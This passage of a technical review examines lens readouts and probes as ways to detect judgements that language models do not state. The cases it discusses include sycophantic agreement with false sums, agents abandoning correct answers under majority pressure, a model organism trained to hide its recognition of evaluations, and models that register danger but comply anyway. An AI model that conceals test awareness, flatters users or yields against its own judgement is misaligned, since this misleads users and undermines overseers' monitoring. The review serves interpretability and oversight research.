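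The twin results come from the models' output and from a probe, so they support the lens readings only indirectly. The twins also still differ in wording, because the moral version has to mention another person, and the probe could have learned to respond to words for other people.

#### Removing the moral direction

The lens also provides directions in the hidden state that researchers can remove. Liga and colleagues subtracted the direction of the other standards' words from that of the moral words. They then removed the resulting direction, reversed it, or replaced it with the direction of the safety words in the last position's hidden state at a quarter, half and three quarters of the model's depth. As controls, they used ten directions built the same way from random pairs of tokens.

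Without the cue "morally" in the prompt, these changes lowered the gap on moral pairs by 2% to 8% in most models. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2B, removal or exchange lowered it by 9% to 11%, and reversal by 19%. The gap on descriptive pairs fell by at most 2%. On the other normative pairs, it fell by about half as much as on moral pairs in three models and not at all in the rest. By the researchers' criteria, the effect was specific to moral pairs in all eight models except Llama-3.2-1B. With the cue, it was specific in only one model.

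The random token pairs rule out the possibility that removing any direction between two words would have had the same effect. The other categories rule out general damage to the model's ability to evaluate. The researchers also cannot have fitted the direction to the test pairs, because it comes from the category words.

The effect is still small, so the category of a pair contributes only a little to the verdict even though the lens reads it reliably. Reversing the direction of the positive answer words minus the negative ones, at three quarters of the depth, changed the gaps far more. In Llama-3.2-1B with the cue, it lowered them by 104% to 112% for all three kinds of pair, which turned the preference for the better version into a slight preference for the worse one. The category's true contribution could be larger than measured, because each intervention changed one position at one layer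 and left any copies of the information elsewhere in place.

Gong and colleagues used a similar control when they replaced one concept's direction with another's in five models. In 15.7% to 59.4% of trials, the new concept's answer entered the top ten and the old concept's answer left it. With random directions of matched size, this happened in at most 1.6% of trials.

### Readings that change with the lens

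The tests so far change the prompt or the answer words and keep one lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) varies only the text used to fit the lens. It applies two Jacobian lenses, one fitted on 100 English web texts and the other on 100 Chinese ones, to the same hidden states. Given a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens returned "London" from layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, and the Chinese lens returned 伦敦, the Chinese name for London.

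Lenses fitted on different languages often disagreed. In Ministral-3-8B, they gave different top tokens on 64% to 100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer and the pair of lenses. Lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1% to 10%, so the choice of language matters much more than the choice of texts within it. In Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51% to 80% of prompts, and using 300 texts per lens gave similar rates. English and German lenses disagreed on 27% to 87%, even though both languages use the same script. Regression-based lenses related to the tuned lens also gave different top tokens when fitted on English and Chinese.

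On 39 of the 80 prompts in Qwen, the English lens produced mostly Latin-script tokens, while the Chinese lens produced mostly Chinese ones. Gurnee et al. had treated English tokens read from a Chinese prompt as evidence that the model computes in English. He et al. argue that the language of the tokens cannot establish this if it depends on the text used to fit the lens.

Many of the disagreements between the English and Chinese lenses concern words and not meaning. To measure this, He and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix. The autoencoder splits each token's row into features shared with related tokens. They then identified the feature that contributed most to each lens's top token. When the two lenses gave different tokens, that feature was the same in 44% of cases in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral. In the remaining cases, the lenses may pick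 up different things, or the autoencoder may split one meaning across multiple features.

Fitting the lens on another language could therefore weaken or eliminate a readout restricted to English words, even though the hidden states would not change. The experiment compared top tokens, so it does not show how far a margin between "yes" and "no" would move. A researcher can measure this by fitting a second lens on text in another language, and a third on new text in the original language to show how much of the change is ordinary variation. Fitting one lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 texts took about 11 hours on a single graphics processor.

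Readings also vary between networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Tuomi compared five such networks. The same contrast between prompts separated the two meanings in every network, but the top ten tokens had an average overlap of only 0.08. A word list taken from one model's readings may therefore fail in another model that separates the same meanings. Answer words named in the prompt are probably less likely to fail, since every network that follows the instruction has to produce one of them.

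## Readings of judgements the model does not state

A model may respond in the same way to a dangerous request and a harmless one, or agree with a claim it could have corrected. Its text then does not show whether it registered the danger or the error. Five studies from 2026 look for evidence of this in intermediate layers, using the Jacobian lens and a restricted vocabulary.

Their procedures have a common outline. The researchers choose words for the judgement in advance, and often words for the opposite judgement as well. They score these words at several layers and combine the scores into a single number M(p) for each prompt p. They then subtract the same number for a matched control prompt p′, or compare a group of prompts with a control group:

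contrast = M(p) − M(p′)

Fixing the words and layers beforehand prevents searching for a combination that happens to work. Averaging over layers reduces noise but can dilute a brief signal. If the margin is −2 at two layers out of eleven and zero at the others, the average is only −0.36. Subtracting the control cancels label bias but leaves the effect of any difference in wording.

### Risky requests to an Italian model

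Davide and Collovà applied this procedure to Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained from scratch on equal amounts of Italian and English. They wrote 124 pairs of Italian prompts in 12 categories of professional risk. In one pair, a nurse asks for the lethal dose of the heart drug digoxin for an elderly patient in one prompt and the therapeutic dose in the other. In another pair, the user claims that 1 + 3 makes five in one prompt and four in the other, and asks the model to confirm it.

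| The model's answers | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Complies with both prompts | 59 |
| Refuses both, and refuses the control out of caution | 20 |
| Refuses both, and refuses the control for lack of information | 23 |
| Refuses only the risky prompt | 22 |

The model behaved the same way on both prompts in the first two groups, which contain 79 pairs (64% of the total). Davide and Collovà set aside the 23 pairs whose control question the model could not answer.

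A search for typical phrases detected the refusals, and a hand check of a sample found no errors. Counting refusals works better for a request for a lethal dose than for a false sum. A model that replied "No, it makes four" would have told the two prompts apart without refusing either. The count may therefore miss a visible distinction in some of the 59 pairs.

For the internal reading, each category has one list of compliance words and one of caution words. In the sycophancy category, the compliance words include *giusto* (right), *vero* (true) and *sì* (yes), and the caution words include *sbagliato* (wrong), *falso* (false) and *no*. M(p) is the highest compliance score minus the highest caution score, averaged over layers 19 to 29 of 32 and over up to 48 tokens of the response. The final score for a pair is

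s = M(risky prompt) − M(control prompt)

Suppose the top compliance word averages 6.0 and the top caution word 5.2 on the risky prompt, and 6.5 and 4.6 on the control. The margins are 0.8 and 1.9, so s = 0.8 − 1.9 = −1.1. The model leans towards compliance on both prompts, but less on the risky one.

Davide and Collovà tested whether the mean of s differed from zero in each category. With 12 tests, one or two p-values might fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. They therefore used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11, and so on until one fails.

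| Category | Pairs | Mean s | Standard deviation | p | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 20 | −1.10 | 1.38 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Disclosure of confidential information | 10 | −1.04 | 0.81 | 0.003 | Yes |
| Copyright | 10 | −3.30 | 3.60 | 0.018 | No |
| Sensitive personal data | 10 | −2.37 | 3.14 | 0.041 | No |
| Harm | 4 | −2.52 | 1.71 | 0.060 | No |
| Administrative impartiality | 10 | +0.52 | 1.43 | 0.276 | No |

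The means in the other six categories ranged from −1.43 to +0.04, and none was significant. The largest effects in the table were not significant after correction because s varied so much from pair to pair. With ten pairs or fewer, these tests could easily miss a real effect.

The two significant results do not yet show that the model distinguishes between prompts it answers alike. Each test used all the pairs in its category, including any on which the model refused only the risky prompt, and Davide and Collovà did not compute the margin separately for the 79 pairs. They also measured the margin while the model was responding, so a response that drifts towards "wrong" or "confidential" would lower the margin by itself.

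The words that differ between the prompts could also produce part of the effect. "Lethal" may raise the caution word *pericoloso* (dangerous) in any sentence, including one from a safety leaflet. In one confidentiality pair, the user wants unpublished revenue figures on a slide, either for outside investors or for the board that approved them, and the mention of outsiders may raise "confidential" in the same way. This is less likely with the sums, because "five" has no special link to "wrong" and is wrong only as the answer to 1 + 3. Changed words can also reduce the effect. One risky copyright prompt asks for a song's lyrics, and the compliance list for that category includes *testo*, which can mean lyrics.

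Davide and Collovà ignore values of s between −1 and +1 when they classify a single pair. They set this range using 18 of the sycophancy pairs that they then classified, so those labels are partly circular, although the means and p-values are unaffected. They intervened on the hidden state in their separate test of false premises but not in this one, so this test cannot show that the lean towards caution influences what the model writes.

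### Danger and alarming words

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) avoid two of these problems. They take their readings at the last token of the prompt, before the model responds, and they use control prompts that sound alarming but ask for something harmless. One might ask how to kill a frozen computer program. The controls come from XSTest and OKTest, and the 313 dangerous prompts come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of forbidden requests.

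One method counts how many of the 100 highest-ranking tokens from the Jacobian lens at each layer belong to a fixed multilingual word list. The list has six groups, including a safety group of words for refusal, risk and illegality, and a compliance group of words for willingness to help. Adding the safety counts over all layers gives a total for each prompt. The main measure, SafetyAUC, is the AUC with which these totals separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

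Another version of the measure weights a word at rank r by 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1 at rank 1 and 0.15 at rank 100. It does this because the first-ranked word is more informative about the state than the hundredth.

A model may register danger and still be inclined to help, so they compute the same AUC for compliance words and combine the two:

safety headroom = SafetyAUC − (ComplianceAUC − 0.5)

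For instance, a SafetyAUC of 0.9 and a ComplianceAUC of 0.6 give a headroom of 0.8. The two figures together are meant to distinguish a model that fails to recognize danger from one that recognizes it and complies anyway, since both may write the same harmful text.

Prosvirnin and colleagues tested five Qwen3 models and Gemma 2 9B, each at three levels of numerical precision. One Qwen model had weakened safety training and another had reinforced safety training. They compared the readings with an independent grader's scores for the models' responses. They report a statistically significant difference in SafetyAUC between models with strong and weak internal safety mechanisms, and they also report that reducing precision affects models differently.

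The harmless controls make it unlikely that isolated alarming words explain the readings. But the two sets of prompts come from different benchmarks, so they may also differ in length, style and topic, which matched pairs would hold constant. The word list contains only word forms that the researchers had observed in the tested models' readings, so it depends on those models.

Refusal words are also a problem because the total covers all layers, including the last few, where the lens predicts the next token. If a model is about to refuse, refusal words will rank highly in those layers simply because they come next, and the reading then reflects a judgement that the model is about to state. A more direct test of unstated recognition would be to compute SafetyAUC using only the dangerous prompts that the model goes on to comply with.

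### Recognizing a test

Both of those studies label prompts by type, but a model may overlook a danger or treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, so the label may not match the model's judgement. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trains a model to produce a label for each prompt. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and a model organism is a model that researchers train to have a property they want to study.

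The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed almost all discussion of evaluations and the sign from the model's reasoning. The sign in the final answer indicates whether the model recognized a test, and the lens has to predict it from earlier hidden states.

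Statements in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, strongly affected how often the sign appeared. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers by default and in 94% with a statement that there was an evaluation. With a statement that there was none, the rate was below 1% on every dataset. Without such statements, the sign mostly followed the exam-like format of a question. It appeared in 72% of answers to prompts that the original model had described as test questions, and in 17% of answers to the others. It was not linked in this way to the original model's remarks that a user was trying to evaluate it. The label therefore indicates that the prompt is a test question more than that the user is testing the model.

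The 22 readouts use the total probability that the lens gives to lists of words, averaged over layers 24 to 58. The researchers took this range from Gurnee and colleagues, not from their own labels. One list contains evaluation words, such as "benchmark", "graded" and "hypothetical", another contains deployment words, such as "customer" and "real", and a third contains 100 unrelated nouns, such as "bicycle". Some readouts use the total for one list, some subtract the total for the unrelated nouns, and some subtract the deployment total from the evaluation total. The readout labelled as Anthropic's uses only two evaluation words, "fictional" and "simulation".

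The table shows the AUC at the most successful position, the last token before the model begins to reason.

| Prompts | Readout labelled as Anthropic's | Evaluation words minus deployment words |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (ordinary user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with cues that suggest a test) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 |

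On Triggers, the 95% confidence interval for the longer lists, 0.454 to 0.578, includes chance. The signal also faded quickly on WildChat, where the AUC fell from 0.821 to 0.678 at the start of the reasoning and to 0.477 halfway through it. The researchers conclude that none of the methods they tried recovers the label reliably.

Even the better figures may be too high, because the researchers picked the best of 22 readouts and 11 positions using the same labels they used to calculate the scores. As a baseline for another method in the study, they tested 12 directions unrelated to evaluation, choosing the best layer for each. At the same position, the 95th percentile of these directions' AUCs was 0.692, not far below the best lens readout's median of 0.717.

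In BBH, a surface cue can be mistaken for awareness. Every prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. When the researchers read the state at that word, the longer lists scored 0.975 and the readout labelled as Anthropic's scored 0.022, which is nearly perfect separation in the wrong direction. The model has processed only one word of the question at that point, so neither readout can reflect recognition of a test question.

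The results elsewhere may be weak because the model represents the evaluation in a form that the word lists do not capture, or because it learned to add the sign after exam-like questions without forming a general idea of being tested. The strong effect of the system prompt is evidence against a purely mechanical link between format and sign, but it does not show that an ordinary exam question activates the same concept.

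### False facts and words for falsity

A low score can be the result of interest in a test of whether a model doubts a claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* fine-tunes Qwen3-8B to treat any statement in a special tag in the system prompt as true. Each training example has a false statement in the tag, followed by an article, textbook passage or similar document that assumes the statement is true. One such statement is that light travels more slowly than sound in air.

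The main behavioural measure is the share of responses that act on the statement without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about statements that were not in the training data, this share rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 statements. A model may respond this way because it accepts the statement or is playing along, so the researchers measured how often words for falsity appeared when they applied the Jacobian lens to middle layers.

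| Model | Statement | Words for falsity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | False, in the tag | Far more than with no statement |
| Model trained on documents about one false statement | That statement | Few |
| Model trained on documents about one false statement | A different false statement | Many |
| Model trained to accept the tag | False, in the tag | Few, as for a true statement |

The models trained on a single statement are the most useful comparison. Their scores fall for the claim they learned but stay high for other false claims, so training on false documents does not simply eliminate words for falsity. When a model would have rejected the statement, the researchers took their readings while it processed a response written by the model trained to accept the tag. The original model's high score therefore cannot come from having written "this is false" itself.

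There is weaker evidence that the model trained on the tag accepts the tagged statements as true. When the researchers put false statements in the system prompt outside the tag, this model scored lower than the original model, though not as close to zero as with the tag. Part of the drop may therefore be a general decline in words for falsity. The model also gave up false claims more readily when challenged than the models trained on a single statement did.

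The researchers then used reinforcement learning that rewarded responses for acting on the statement and never naming the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the reasoning. They warn that this could teach the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing what it believes, and that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. The reward did not include the lens score, but the two aren't fully independent. The lens reads words that the model is disposed to say, and rewarding the model for never expressing doubt may make it less disposed to say words of doubt.

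### Agents that yield to a majority

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, study a model that gives up a correct answer when other speakers disagree. They first tried to read the model's own answer at a layer chosen in advance, after a coordinator had told the model which multiple-choice letter to report regardless of that answer. The model's own letter ranked first in 0 of 1,000 cases. A readout restricted to the answer words may therefore show only what the model is about to say, even when its own answer is known to be different.

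Ni and Zou then looked for a premise behind the answer. For example, they asked the model for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. The answer is Madrid, and the intermediate step, Spain, appears nowhere in the conversation. The model first answered alone, and then three scripted speakers all said Rome. As the model began its second answer, Ni and Zou checked whether the top 100 tokens included a word for Spain and, as a control, a word for the intermediate step of an unrelated question. The score is the hit rate for Spain minus the hit rate for the control, averaged over a fixed range of layers.

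They registered their hypotheses, layers and types of question for each model before collecting its test data. The table covers only cases in which the model gave in, except for the column showing how often it did.

| Model | Gave in | Score with its earlier answer visible | Score with its earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
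| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Three of the four models still represented Spain while answering "Rome". Llama barely did so until Ni and Zou replaced its first answer in the conversation with a note that it had submitted one. This change also shows that the models were not merely inferring Spain from the word "Madrid".

The two scores for Qwen3.5-4B come from different sets of questions. The model gave in on about 50 of 668 questions when its earlier answer was visible, and on 89% when it was hidden. The fall from 0.85 to 0.43 may therefore reflect the different sets of questions as well as whether the earlier answer was visible.

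With the earlier answer visible, the logit lens scored at most 0.06 in the first three models. Gemma gives the fairest comparison, because Ni and Zou chose its layers without considering the logit lens and predicted that the Jacobian lens would have no advantage. When Gemma kept its answer, the Jacobian lens scored 0.61 and the logit lens 0.54. When Gemma gave in, they scored 0.24 and 0.05 respectively. The Jacobian lens's advantage depends on the cut-off at 100 tokens. When Ni and Zou compared ranks directly, the logit lens also placed the original premise above the control, and in Gemma its margin was slightly larger than the Jacobian lens's.

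The registered rules differed between models. Ni and Zou had planned to count only the top ten tokens, but no layer met their criterion in the first model's development data, so they changed the limit to 100. They also relaxed one validation check after seeing that Qwen3.6-27B would narrowly fail it on development data. They recorded each change before testing the model that prompted it.

### When a reading supports the word "knows"

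A word can score highly for at least three reasons. The prompt may evoke it, as "Rome" evokes "Italy". The model may consider it but reject it, or adopt it only for the sake of argument. Or the model may endorse it, treating the corresponding claim as true. Only endorsement resembles knowledge, but the lens gives the same kind of score in all three cases. The controls in these studies distinguish some of these cases.

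| Control | Study | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests with alarming words | Prosvirnin and colleagues | Recognizing danger from reacting to isolated words |
| A correct sum and an incorrect one | Davide and Collovà | Detecting an error from reacting to the words used |
| A wrong answer that speakers mention but do not support | Ni and Zou | Going along with an answer from having read it |
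| An instruction to assume a wrong premise | Ni and Zou | Working with a premise from having read it |
| One false claim, in models trained and not trained to accept it | *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* | Rejecting a claim from raising no objection to it |

In one of Ni and Zou's comparisons, the speakers supported the correct answer, but one said it had briefly considered the wrong one. Models that later gave in under pressure represented the premise behind the wrong answer (Italy, in the example) more strongly than models that had only read this remark, so mention alone does not explain the score. The models may still have only been considering that premise, especially since they also represented Spain and only one of the two countries can be right.

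Ni and Zou checked their readout on development data by instructing models to assume a wrong premise. They accepted a model for testing only if the premise scored much higher when a moderator asked the model to assume it than when a speaker merely mentioned it. The readout therefore responds to assumptions that no one has claimed are true, so a high score alone cannot show whether the model believes a premise or is only assuming it.

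Spain's high score, too, may come simply from processing the question, which refers to the country where the Sagrada Família is located. The score shows that the model still represents the premise after giving in, but not that it still judges Madrid to be the correct answer. Ni and Zou make the same distinction by applying the term "dissent" to a represented premise and not to a belief.

Words that express a verdict on a claim, such as "false" and "wrong", come closer to endorsement than names such as "Spain", but they can still score highly when a model is only evaluating whether the claim is false. The most informative tests keep the text nearly constant and change whether the claim is true, or whether the model has learned to accept it. The tests with sums and false facts do this, though the model can still state the error in its response to the sums.

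The lens could also be tested on negation, using prompts from the evaluation-awareness study. Its system prompts state either that an evaluation is under way or that none is, and the section sign follows the meaning of the statement. If the lens's score for evaluation words rose equally after both statements, the prompt would only be evoking those words. If the score rose only after the affirmative statement, the reading would reflect what the prompt asserts, although the model might still be following the statement without believing it.

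## Comparisons with generated answers and trained classifiers

The simplest way to learn a model's judgement is to ask for it and read the answer. A researcher who has labelled examples can also train a linear probe. A restricted readout at an intermediate layer is most useful when there are no labels and the written answer may hide the judgement, or when the researcher wants to see how an answer develops across layers. If the only goal is to classify accurately or with little compute, another method is often better.

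### What each method needs

| Method | Labels | Question in the prompt | Access | Computation for each case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | None | Yes | Text | Full pass over the prompt, then one step per generated token |
| Final-layer margin | None | Yes | Output logits | Full pass over the prompt |
| Restricted readout at layer ℓ | None | Usually | Hidden states and unembedding matrix | Pass over the prompt up to layer ℓ |
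| Linear probe | Often hundreds | No | Hidden states | Almost nothing beyond the pass the model makes anyway |
| Linear probe after a question | Fewer | Yes | Hidden states | Pass over the text and the question up to layer ℓ |

A tuned lens or Jacobian lens can take hours to fit, but researchers can then use it for every question. A probe trains in seconds on an ordinary processor once they have the hidden states, although they need new labels for each new question.

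### The cost of text and the cost of layers

Reading a score instead of generating text can save a lot of computation, even when the score comes from the final layer. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and the model would write 500 tokens of reasoning before its answer. If passing one token through every layer is one unit of work, and we ignore the extra computation for attention in longer texts, the written answer takes about 700 units. Of these, 500 must run one after another, because each generated token depends on the one before. Comparing the final-layer logits of "yes" and "no" at the end of the prompt takes 200 units, which saves 500. Stopping at layer 24 of 32 takes 150 units, which saves another 50.

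Reading a score from the final layer saves almost no computation if the model would have answered in one word, because the pass over the prompt already produces that word. Stopping at an earlier layer saves none if the model has to write a response anyway, as when an operator monitors a chatbot, because writing uses the upper layers. Reasoning can also change the answer, so a score taken at the end of the prompt may differ from the final answer.

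### SimLens

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models*, try to stop early without relying on a linear translation. Their method, SimLens, works as follows for questions with one-token answers:

1. The prompt passes through the first ℓ layers as usual.
2. SimLens keeps the hidden states of the start token, a marker that opens every input, and of a candidate answer token. It drops all the others.
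3. These two states pass through the remaining layers.
4. The unembedding matrix converts the answer token's final state into scores, and the highest-scoring candidate is the answer.

With n tokens in the prompt and L layers in the model, the cost relative to a full pass is roughly

ℓ/L + (1 − ℓ/L) · 2/n

For a 200-token prompt and a stop halfway up, this is 0.505, so the two extra tokens cost almost nothing.

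A token cannot attend to later tokens, so the start token's state is the same for every prompt, and all information about the question must come from the answer token. The start token probably serves as a position that the upper attention heads normally attend to. Removing it lowered accuracy by 20 and 38 points on HeadQA and by less than 3 points on the other two datasets. A correct result shows that the upper layers can produce the answer from the answer token's state at layer ℓ without attending to the prompt again, though they may still do part of the computation.

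Ma and colleagues tested two 32-layer models on science questions (ARC), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and healthcare questions (HeadQA). The table gives the accuracy of SimLens at its best layer and of their "naive" baseline, which decodes the same layer directly. The speedups are for SimExit, a system that checks a low-compute linear approximation of SimLens every few layers. When the approximation's probabilities are concentrated on few enough tokens, SimExit stops the full pass and finishes with SimLens.

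| Model | Dataset | Layer | SimLens | Baseline | Speedup at best accuracy | Speedup with up to 1 point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | ARC | 24 | 70.6% | 20.4% | 1.16× | 1.16× |
| LLaMA-7B | BoolQ | 16 | 84.9% | 0.0% | 1.05× | 1.34× |
| LLaMA-7B | HeadQA | 19 | 43.6% | 16.9% | 1.14× | 1.67× |
| Vicuna-7B | ARC | 26 | 75.4% | 72.9% | 1.41× | 1.52× |
| Vicuna-7B | BoolQ | 21 | 84.6% | 10.1% | 0.97× | 0.97× |
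| Vicuna-7B | HeadQA | 20 | 51.2% | 30.6% | 1.16× | 1.73× |

The average gain of 43 points over the baseline is a poor measure of the method, because the baseline scored zero on yes-or-no questions. This almost certainly means that it chose from the whole vocabulary, like the main readout in the fake-news study. The logit lens reached 83.9% on BoolQ, only one point below SimLens. Comparing accuracy by layer is more informative. On ARC, SimLens matched the full model's accuracy by layer 18, whereas the logit lens began to rise above chance only at layer 21 and stayed below SimLens until layer 28. A tuned lens trained on ARC reached 70.6% on ARC but only 52.6% on BoolQ, possibly because its training text was narrow. Belrose and colleagues fitted their tuned lens on general text.

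The average speedup was 1.15× at the best accuracy and 1.40× when up to a point of accuracy was lost. These figures compare amounts of computation. Vicuna became slightly slower on BoolQ. The gain also disappears for longer answers, because each new token needs stored values from the layers that earlier tokens skipped. By an upper-bound estimate, filling in those values would make a five-token answer take 1.9 times as much computation as a full pass, and a 20-token answer 6.2 times as much.

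Ma and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the datasets, so the accuracies do not describe the original models. Accuracy also depended on the choice of answer token. In one test on ARC, it was 61.4% when the token was the correct option, 48.2% when it was a wrong one, and about 25%, the guessing rate, when it had no meaning. A fair test must therefore supply every option in turn or pick one without looking at the label, and Ma and colleagues do not make clear which they did in the main experiments.

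Other evidence also suggests that the model's own layers recover more from a hidden state than a direct translation does. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into another prompt and has the model put it into words. Over 8,864 reasoning steps, Patchscopes alone detected the correct answer in 24.4% of cases, and the logit lens alone did so in at most 1.5%. The paper concludes that the logit lens is conservative. However, Patchscopes runs the hidden state through additional layers, which may have computed some of the extra answers.

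### Asking a question and then training a probe

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI compared asking the model, probing it, and combining the two. They used hidden states from a version of GPT-4o on four tasks.

| Task | Material | Test cases, positive / negative |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Passages labelled by experts | 149 / 373 |
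| Violence | Passages labelled by experts | 222 / 300 |
| Factual errors | The model's own answers to SimpleQA questions | 1,013 / 1,017 |
| Sentiment | Film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes | 871 / 835 |

Their combined method, prompted probing, appends a question to the text, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", with an instruction to answer Yes or No. They then train a linear probe on the hidden state of the last token. The zero-shot baseline, which needs no training, is the final-layer margin between "Yes" and "No". They also tested a plain probe on the text without a question, and a probe that takes each sparse-autoencoder feature's highest value across the text.

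The best method depends on how much labelled data there is and on whether the operator can afford another pass for the question.

| Labelled data | Extra pass affordable | No extra pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | Final-layer margin | None of these methods |
| A little | Prompted probe, with the margin still a strong rival | A plain or feature probe, both weaker than a prompted one on most tasks |
| Plenty | Prompted probe | Feature probe, or a plain probe if no autoencoder is available |

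With enough data, all three probes could beat the margin, and on factual errors they beat it clearly. However, Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions on which all five were right or all five were wrong. Every answer to a question therefore has the same label, so the probes may have succeeded by detecting obscure questions rather than wrong answers.

A classifier that combined the prompted probe with the margin did no better than the better of the two alone, so the margin seems to add little where the probe is better. The best layer for probing was about 75% of the way through the model. Tillman and Mossing did not read "Yes" and "No" from that layer, so their study, unlike Davide and Collovà's on Minerva-7B, does not compare a probe with an intermediate readout.

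Placing the question only after the text saves computation, and it worked almost as well as placing it both before and after. Suppose an operator has ten 30-token questions about a 1,000-token passage. If each question comes first, the model has to reprocess the passage every time, for a total of 10,300 tokens. If the passage comes first, the model can process it once and reuse the result, for a total of 1,300. A restricted readout can use the same arrangement.

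The margin might perform better than these results suggest. Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording the questions and did not let the model reason before answering. They also report informally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence.

### What a probe can find that two words cannot

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much of the information in a hidden state is lost when only two word scores are kept. They showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. They trained probes to predict other properties of that object from the full hidden state, from tuned-lens scores for the top two answer tokens at every layer, or from the two final logits. The table gives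 the probes' balanced accuracy for Llama-3.2-11B.

| Property | Guessing | Hidden state, best layer | Two word scores at every layer | Two final logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Shape | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Size | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The final logits contain almost no information about the object's colour and shape, but the word scores from all layers together contain a lot. The scores for "yes" and "no" at intermediate layers must therefore vary with these properties as well as with the answer. This is a reason to distrust a small margin between the two scores at a middle layer, even when the question is clear.

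The ranking is similar for predicting other agents' behaviour. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026), a small model observes bargaining and negotiation games, and a classifier predicts the players' decisions. Adding the small model's hidden states to ordinary features of the game and its text clearly improved the predictions, while adding its logit helped only marginally. Adding the logit to a classifier that already had the hidden states did not help. In bargaining, the AUC was 0.793 without the logit and 0.791 with it.

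Some decisions have no obvious pair of words to compare. A reasoning model that can call a tool, such as a search engine, may write hundreds of tokens before it does so. The first token after the prompt is part of the reasoning whatever the model decides, so next-token scores help little. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool, using the hidden state just before the reasoning began. They tested both models on two benchmarks. The best layer's AUC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It fell early in the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The predictions before and after the reasoning agreed in more than 80% of cases.

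A probe could reach a high AUC before the reasoning even if the model has not yet decided. Some prompts in one benchmark list no tools, so no tool call is possible. The other benchmark combines a set of solvable requests with a separate set in which no tool fits, so a probe might detect which set a prompt comes from. A classifier trained on the prompt's text alone would show how much of the result these cues explain.

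Esakkiraja and colleagues also calculated the difference between the average hidden state before tool calls and the average in other cases, then added or subtracted a multiple of it at one layer. With the strongest changes, 11% to 58% of tool calls disappeared and 21% to 79% of the other cases became tool calls, depending on the model and benchmark. In one example, Qwen was asked to play a song but had only a volume control, and it set the volume to 100. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. This is good evidence that the tool-call direction affects tool calls. But the researchers applied the change throughout the reasoning and the answer, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the state before reasoning.

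### When a probe learns a correlate

Because a probe can use any direction, it can also learn something that merely correlates with the label. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. A probe trained on 900 tasks predicted this label on 2,250 others with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. They used the probe's prediction to start the model's response with a sentence stating whether it needed a tool. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. The best alternative based on prompting or written reasoning reduced calls by only 4.2% at a similar accuracy.

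The probe is clearly useful, but its success does not show that the models "know" when they need a tool. Many of the hard tasks involve trillion-scale arithmetic or invented facts, and a probe can predict failure from the size of the numbers even if the model never assesses its own ability. Sun and colleagues report AUCs of at least 0.83 within each level of difficulty, so the probe detects more than the level. However, each level mixes 15 kinds of task, which the probe could learn to tell apart. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trains separate probes for whether the model needs a tool and whether it chooses to use one, since success at predicting one does not establish that the other can be predicted.

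Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check for a related problem, which is that a probe can memorize its task. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

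| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

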